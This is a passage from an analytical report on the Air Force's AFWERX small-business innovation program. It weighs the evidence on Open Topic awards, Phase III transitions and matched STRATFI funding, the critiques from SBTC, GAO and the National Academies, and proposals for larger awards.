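SBTC also thought the draft's own tables contradicted its conclusion, because about 32 percent of firms in Conventional topics later won non-SBIR defense contracts, compared with 15 percent in the Open Topic. But these averages mostly reflect which firms applied. GAO estimated from the same draft that 35.2 percent of firms that narrowly won Conventional awards got such a contract, compared with 31.9 percent of those that narrowly lost, so most of the winners that got contracts would have gotten them anyway. In the Open Topic, the rates were lower but the gap was larger, with 18.1 percent of narrow winners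 and 10.6 percent of narrow losers getting contracts.

SBTC also disputes that repeat awards are a fault. It says the Air Force should fund the best proposal regardless of who submits it, just as it keeps returning to its large contractors. This is a reasonable defense of any single award, but it is less convincing for the program as a whole if winning leads mainly to more SBIR awards, although the evidence for that is statistically weak.

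SBTC's other two objections are about the purpose of SBIR, so a better study would not settle them. SBTC argues that a defense program should aim to equip the armed forces, and that the best sign of success is a program manager choosing to spend money on the technology. Venture capitalists want products that can grow quickly in large markets, which may not be what the military needs. In SBTC's view, AFWERX is putting defense money into technology that Silicon Valley was already funding.

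Congress made private-sector commercialization one of SBIR's aims, so it is reasonable to measure investment. But SBTC is right that a company can raise money without supplying equipment to anyone.

The last objection is about secrecy. SBTC writes that if a technology is for sale around the world, "then all our adversaries already have it", and that the Air Force can keep an advantage only in technology it pays for itself. It adds that patents publish an invention's details, and that commercial startups may have foreign investors or staff from rival countries. Federal agencies now have to assess SBIR applicants for foreign risks, which addresses part of the concern about investors and staff but doesn't keep adversaries from buying products on the open market.

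Roper would presumably answer with the example of small drones, an industry that the United States lost and its military turned out to need. SBTC agrees that some commercial technology, such as 5G, is useful to the Air Force. It objects mainly to leaving only a fifth of the money for military-only work. By January 2022 the Air Force had moved toward SBTC's position, planning about 40 percent each for Open and Conventional topics and 20 percent for larger follow-on awards.

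### Limits of the evidence

The contract results track companies rather than the technology the Air Force funded, because Howell and colleagues counted any non-SBIR defense contract above $50,000, for any product. One of their success stories, the rocket company Aevum, won an Open Topic award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a feasibility study to lead to a launch contract. Comparing winners with narrow losers should remove such coincidences on average, but it cannot show that the military adopted the technology it paid to develop.

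GAO could not reliably link Phase III contracts to the awards that led to them, because officials sometimes mislabel these contracts and federal databases miss many subcontracts. In 2025, GAO still found the data too unreliable to show whether open or conventional topics lead to better commercial results.

In 2022 GAO also warned that Open Topic companies may start with more mature products, which would make the program look better at commercializing technology than it is. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between the two programs than for comparisons of Open Topic winners with Open Topic losers, whose products were probably about as mature. GAO's other complaints were that AFVentures' impact report left out women-owned companies and used unchecked data on company size. According to GAO, the Air Force has since addressed both.

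The program has also changed since 2019. About half of the Open Topic applicants in the study won, so the cutoff fell near the middle of the field. In fiscal 2023, 16 percent of open proposals across the Defense Department were accepted, so a company that narrowly misses the cutoff today is probably stronger than one that narrowly missed it then. Phase I awards can now be much larger. GAO also rated more than half of the department's open topics in 2023 as "somewhat narrow", so the "open" label doesn't reliably show how broad a topic is.

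Two of the authors had ties to the program's owners. Rathje had directed AFVentures, and Howell was an unpaid special government employee of the Defense Department to do the research. The code is public, but the applications and scores are not, which makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

Even a perfect comparison of narrow winners and narrow losers could not show whether the industry as a whole grew, as Roper wanted. If investors choose a winner over a loser, the gap between the two grows without any new money entering the industry.

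The study also covers only a small part of what AFWERX spends. In fiscal 2020 the Air Force made 1,107 Open Topic awards worth $381 million. If all of them had been $50,000 Phase I awards, the total would have been about $55 million, so most of the money went to Phase II. Howell and colleagues had too few cases to test Open Topic Phase II awards, and they found no effect of Conventional Phase II awards on any outcome.

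## Does the military go on to buy what it funds?

If the Air Force pays for prototypes but never buys the products, it gets little for its money, and investors will give up on the government as a customer, as Roper warned. *The Warfighter's Pipeline* (Berkenstock and Chung, 2025), a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, estimates how much a company has to sell to keep investors interested. It starts from a typical US venture fund, which manages about $500 million and relies on four or five companies for most of its returns. To matter to that fund, a company must eventually bring in roughly $250 million to $750 million a year. Foreign and civilian sales can supply part of this, but many promising companies build only for the US military and intelligence agencies.

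### Why prototypes stall

The program offices that would buy a finished product are separate from AFWERX and plan their budgets years ahead, and Congress approves the money for particular purposes. When a prototype succeeds, the office that wants it often has no money set aside for it, so it must take money from a project already under way. Berkenstock and Chung argue that officials have little reason to do this, because they can miss a promotion for backing a startup that fails and get no comparable reward if it succeeds.

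Startups cannot wait long for the next budget. A round of investment typically pays for 18 to 24 months of work, and Phase II alone can last two years. If a program office waits for the Phase II results before it requests money, the company may run out of cash before the money arrives. A commercial customer might sign a contract promising to buy a product once it works, but the Pentagon usually lacks the authority to do so.

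Many prototypes need far more work before anyone could buy them. The Pentagon rates technical maturity on a scale from 1 (an idea) to 9 (successful use). The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) cites an estimate that moving a single component from level 3 to level 6 takes about $20 million and five years. A Phase II award covers about a tenth of that cost.

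The National Academies add that all defense research faces this gap, and that nobody should expect SBIR managers to have more success with it than others do. This is a fair defense of AFWERX's staff, but the strategy still depends on the military making these purchases.

### What AFWERX counts as a transition

AFWERX's main evidence that follow-on purchases happen is its tally of Phase III contracts. AFWERX says in its 2024 report that 470 companies won Phase III contracts worth a total of $1.44 billion in fiscal 2024, from the Air Force or other government customers. It puts the total since fiscal 2019 at 1,881 companies and nearly $7.5 billion.

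The company counts are hard to reconcile with those of a year earlier. In its 2023 report, AFWERX reported 148 Phase III awards for fiscal 2023 and 472 since fiscal 2019. In its 2024 report, it gave 420 for fiscal 2023 alone. It also labeled the 1,881 "total transitions" in one place, so it probably added up annual counts. If so, it counted a company with contracts in three different years three times.

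The annual totals show a clearer trend. The Air Force's Phase III funding was $819 million in fiscal 2022 and $958 million in fiscal 2023 (the 2023 report says "billion" for both, evidently a misprint). The total then rose 50 percent in one year, to $1.44 billion. Part of that increase may come from counting other agencies, which can be large customers. ICON, a company that 3D-prints buildings and has worked on several military bases, received its $57.2 million Phase III contract from NASA.

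A Phase III contract can also pay for more research instead of a purchase, although AFWERX describes Phase III as the point where a technology moves "beyond prototypes into real-world use". The 2024 report lists nine success stories under the heading "Transitions", but only two mention a Phase III contract. Several of the others are based on STRATFI awards, which still include SBIR money. For instance, Boom Supersonic received a $60 million STRATFI contract to explore using its planned airliner to transport senior officials.

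One of the two is Varda, which makes drugs in orbit and brings them back in small capsules. It won its first SBIR contract in 2021 to study whether the capsules could carry hypersonic experiments. In late 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave it a four-year Phase III contract worth about $48 million to develop and use them for that purpose. The Air Force is paying to use a vehicle that Varda built for a commercial business. But the customer is a laboratory with a research budget, so the contract does not give Varda a place in a program of record.

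### Did Open Topics weaken transition?

SBTC argued in 2021 that the Air Force had damaged a system that was starting to work. Air Force Phase III contracts had risen from $392 million in fiscal 2018 to $855 million in fiscal 2020. SBTC credited part of the growth to program managers' larger role in choosing topics and winners. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2021, the total was $359 million, about a third less than the $542 million in the same period a year earlier.

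This complaint is well reasoned, since a program manager who helps write a topic can start planning the funding before the prototype exists. SBTC also reported that the Navy's program, which worked closely with its program offices, led to about $2 in Phase III contracts for each SBIR dollar, twice the Air Force's rate.

But the 2021 figures came too early to prove the point. AFWERX ran its first Open Topic in mid-2018 and made its first STRATFI awards in 2020, so few of those companies could have finished their prototypes. SBTC objected to Howell and colleagues' study because awards from 2017 to 2019 had not had time to mature, and the same objection applies to SBTC's own count. Most Phase III contracts in 2021, and most of the earlier rise, probably came from older Conventional awards.

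If AFWERX's annual figures are comparable with SBTC's, Air Force Phase III funding also recovered, to close to its 2020 level by fiscal 2022 and above it in 2023. But AFWERX's budget had grown too. In both fiscal 2023 and 2024, Phase III contracts came to about 80 cents for each dollar of that budget, well short of the return SBTC reported for the Navy. The comparison is rough because contracts lag awards by years, but it supports SBTC's complaint more than the 2021 drop does.

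A second weakness SBTC found is that one company held most of the STRATFI winners' Air Force Phase III money. Five winners had Phase III contracts in fiscal 2020 and 2021, worth $87.1 million in total, and Anduril held $72.6 million of that. A venture investor would expect one company to bring in most of the return, but the Air Force can learn little from the total about a typical winner's chances.

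SBTC also doubted, on legal grounds, that an Open Topic award justifies a Phase III contract without a new competition. The company may have beaten 1,300 others, but none of them was trying to solve the same problem. SBTC expected rivals to protest such contracts.

### What the matched awards show

STRATFI and TACFI should give a better signal of demand, because someone other than AFWERX has to pay. In fiscal 2024 AFWERX selected 31 STRATFI and 127 TACFI projects and valued the year's awards at $1.99 billion. That exceeds AFWERX's budget of $1.8 billion, so it must include matching money. Under the programs' ceilings, SBIR could have supplied at most about $719 million for these projects.

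According to AFWERX, one group of STRATFI companies received $241 million from SBIR, $466 million from other government budgets and $257 million from private investors. The $466 million is the most encouraging figure, because those government offices had other uses for the money. The private share is less impressive, at about one dollar for each SBIR dollar. Companies in the first STRATFI competition had offered more than three private dollars for each SBIR dollar they requested.

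The totals need some caution because the 2023 report gives two figures for government matching funds for roughly the same earlier group of STRATFI and TACFI companies, $274 million on one page and $449 million on another. The totals are also commitments spread over as much as four years, and Berkenstock and Chung warn that the government's part of a STRATFI award may arrive late or not at all.

Matching money is weak evidence that an award brought in investment that would not have happened otherwise, because companies could count private investment from the 24 months before the award. A startup could raise $30 million, win a STRATFI award a year later and announce the earlier money as part of the deal. Of the 65 companies with STRATFI contracts between 2019 and 2024, 38 were venture-backed. Berkenstock and Chung found that these 38 raised an average of $31.22 million in the 18 months before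 the award and $31.17 million in the 18 months after it.

Successful startups usually raise larger sums as they grow, so a flat average is disappointing. STRATFI may still have had an effect, as some winners might have raised much less without it. Nobody has compared STRATFI winners with applicants that narrowly missed out, as Howell and colleagues did for Phase I.

### The case for larger awards

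Berkenstock and Chung want Congress to extend STRATFI's matching model to the whole Defense Department. They blame the program's weak results on the size and timing of its funding. Investors expect a company to have $15 million to $20 million in annual revenue before they invest the roughly $50 million that usually pays for a complete, tested prototype. A maximum STRATFI award with private matching provides $30 million of government money over four years, or $7.5 million a year.

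Their alternative has two stages of two years each. The first would combine $10 million from SBIR with $10 million from a program office, and the second would double both amounts. Private investors would match the government's total in each stage, and only money raised after the award would count. The second stage would give investors a new reason to commit and let the military drop a company that had performed badly.

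Congress long barred agencies from using SBIR money for administration, but a pilot program now lets them use 3 percent of it. Berkenstock and Chung would also allow perhaps another 1 percent, so that the services could hire more technical evaluators and make awards faster.

Berkenstock and Chung's most ambitious idea is a fund to cover program offices' matching contributions. Congress could create it with a levy on other programs, and offices would compete for the money instead of cutting their own projects. This would remove a real obstacle, but it would also make a match weaker evidence that an office wants the product. Roper had tested internal customers' interest by making them risk their own money, and an office spending from a special fund gives up much less. Berkenstock and Chung suggest releasing the money only to offices that have planned for a later purchase, which would help if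 someone enforced that condition.

Larger awards would also go to fewer companies. The paper proposes reserving 30 to 50 percent of SBIR budgets for these awards. It estimates the Air Force and Space Force SBIR budget at $1.2 billion a year, so that share would fund only 12 to 20 companies at $30 million each.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies reviewed the whole Defense Department. Between 2012 and 2020, the department spent $13.5 billion on Phase I and Phase II awards, and the companies that received them won $59.2 billion in other defense contracts, more than $4 for each SBIR dollar. The National Academies warn that this ratio is not a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is further government spending. That total also includes contracts for products unrelated to a company's SBIR work.

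Most of these companies stayed in research. Among those with other defense funding, 85 percent had research contracts, and the National Academies "rarely found evidence of direct procurement". Gaps in contract records, which GAO had also found, may partly explain this. Technology can also reach the military after a larger company buys the startup. The National Academies counted 567 SBIR companies that had been acquired by 2022, including 95 bought by major defense contractors.

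The review also compared SBIR companies with more than 34,000 other firms that did federal research. Companies with one or two Phase I awards were only slightly more likely than those firms to win other defense contracts, while companies with five or more were about 20 percentage points more likely. The National Academies see repeated awards as a way to learn the Pentagon's procedures and meet its buyers, a view that supports SBTC's defense of frequent winners.

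Still, this is a correlation. A company whose work suits the military will tend to win more SBIR awards and more contracts of other kinds, even if neither causes the other. Howell and colleagues used a method that handles this problem better and found no clear gain in defense contracts from a Conventional award.

These results are weak evidence about AFWERX in particular, because the data cover every service and end in 2020, too soon for most Open Topic companies to have sold anything. The link between SBIR awards and later contracts was generally strongest in the Army and Navy. The review relied mainly on interviews with program managers and on Howell and colleagues' work to assess Open Topics. It concluded that Open Topics bring in new companies and work better in large organizations such as the Air Force. Smaller agencies struggled to find evaluators and received many proposals they had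 no use for. The National Academies therefore advised Congress to allow Open Topics but stop requiring them.

### The lapse and the new awards

The National Academies, writing while SBIR's renewal was pending, also urged Congress to make the program permanent. Because its authority was temporary, new awards halted from October 2025 to April 2026, and a company that finished Phase I in the autumn had no Phase II award to move on to. Six months is a quarter to a third of the time that money from a typical investment round lasts, and companies without investors presumably had even less money to get them through the halt.

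After the renewal, AFWERX began offering the Strategic Breakthrough award. Its $30 million ceiling is double STRATFI's and equals the total Berkenstock and Chung had proposed. The table compares the government money each kind of award would provide in a year.

| Award | SBIR money | Government match | Length | Government money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATFI, largest award with private matching | $15 million | $15 million | 4 years | $7.5 million |
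| Strategic Breakthrough, largest award with the smallest program-budget share | $30 million | $6 million | 4 years | $9 million |
| Berkenstock and Chung's first stage | $10 million | $10 million | 2 years | $10 million |
| Berkenstock and Chung's second stage | $20 million | $20 million | 2 years | $20 million |

The new award is larger, but the eventual buyer may have to contribute less. The award can require as little as 20 cents for each SBIR dollar, compared with at least a dollar of government money under STRATFI, though the 20 cents must come from the Pentagon budgets that pay for military programs. Whether the new award leads to more purchases will depend partly on how many program offices pay more than the minimum.

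### Starting from a validated need

Under Col. Nathan Stuckey, AFWERX now starts with needs that the Air Force has already validated and groups companies around them. It still looks for commercial technology in small companies and still wants private investors to share the cost, but it gives up some of the freedom of the early Open Topics.

The change moves AFWERX toward SBTC's request that it match topics to the interests of program offices. It should spare companies months of looking for someone to sign a memorandum. But the Air Force may miss uses it has not thought of, and Howell and colleagues saw finding such uses as one of the Open Topic's main benefits. The risk depends largely on how broadly officials describe a need. For example, Varda could have answered a call for cheaper hypersonic tests, but not one that specified a new kind of test rocket.

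A validated need can still lack a budget, unless a program office starts planning for a purchase while the companies are building their prototypes.
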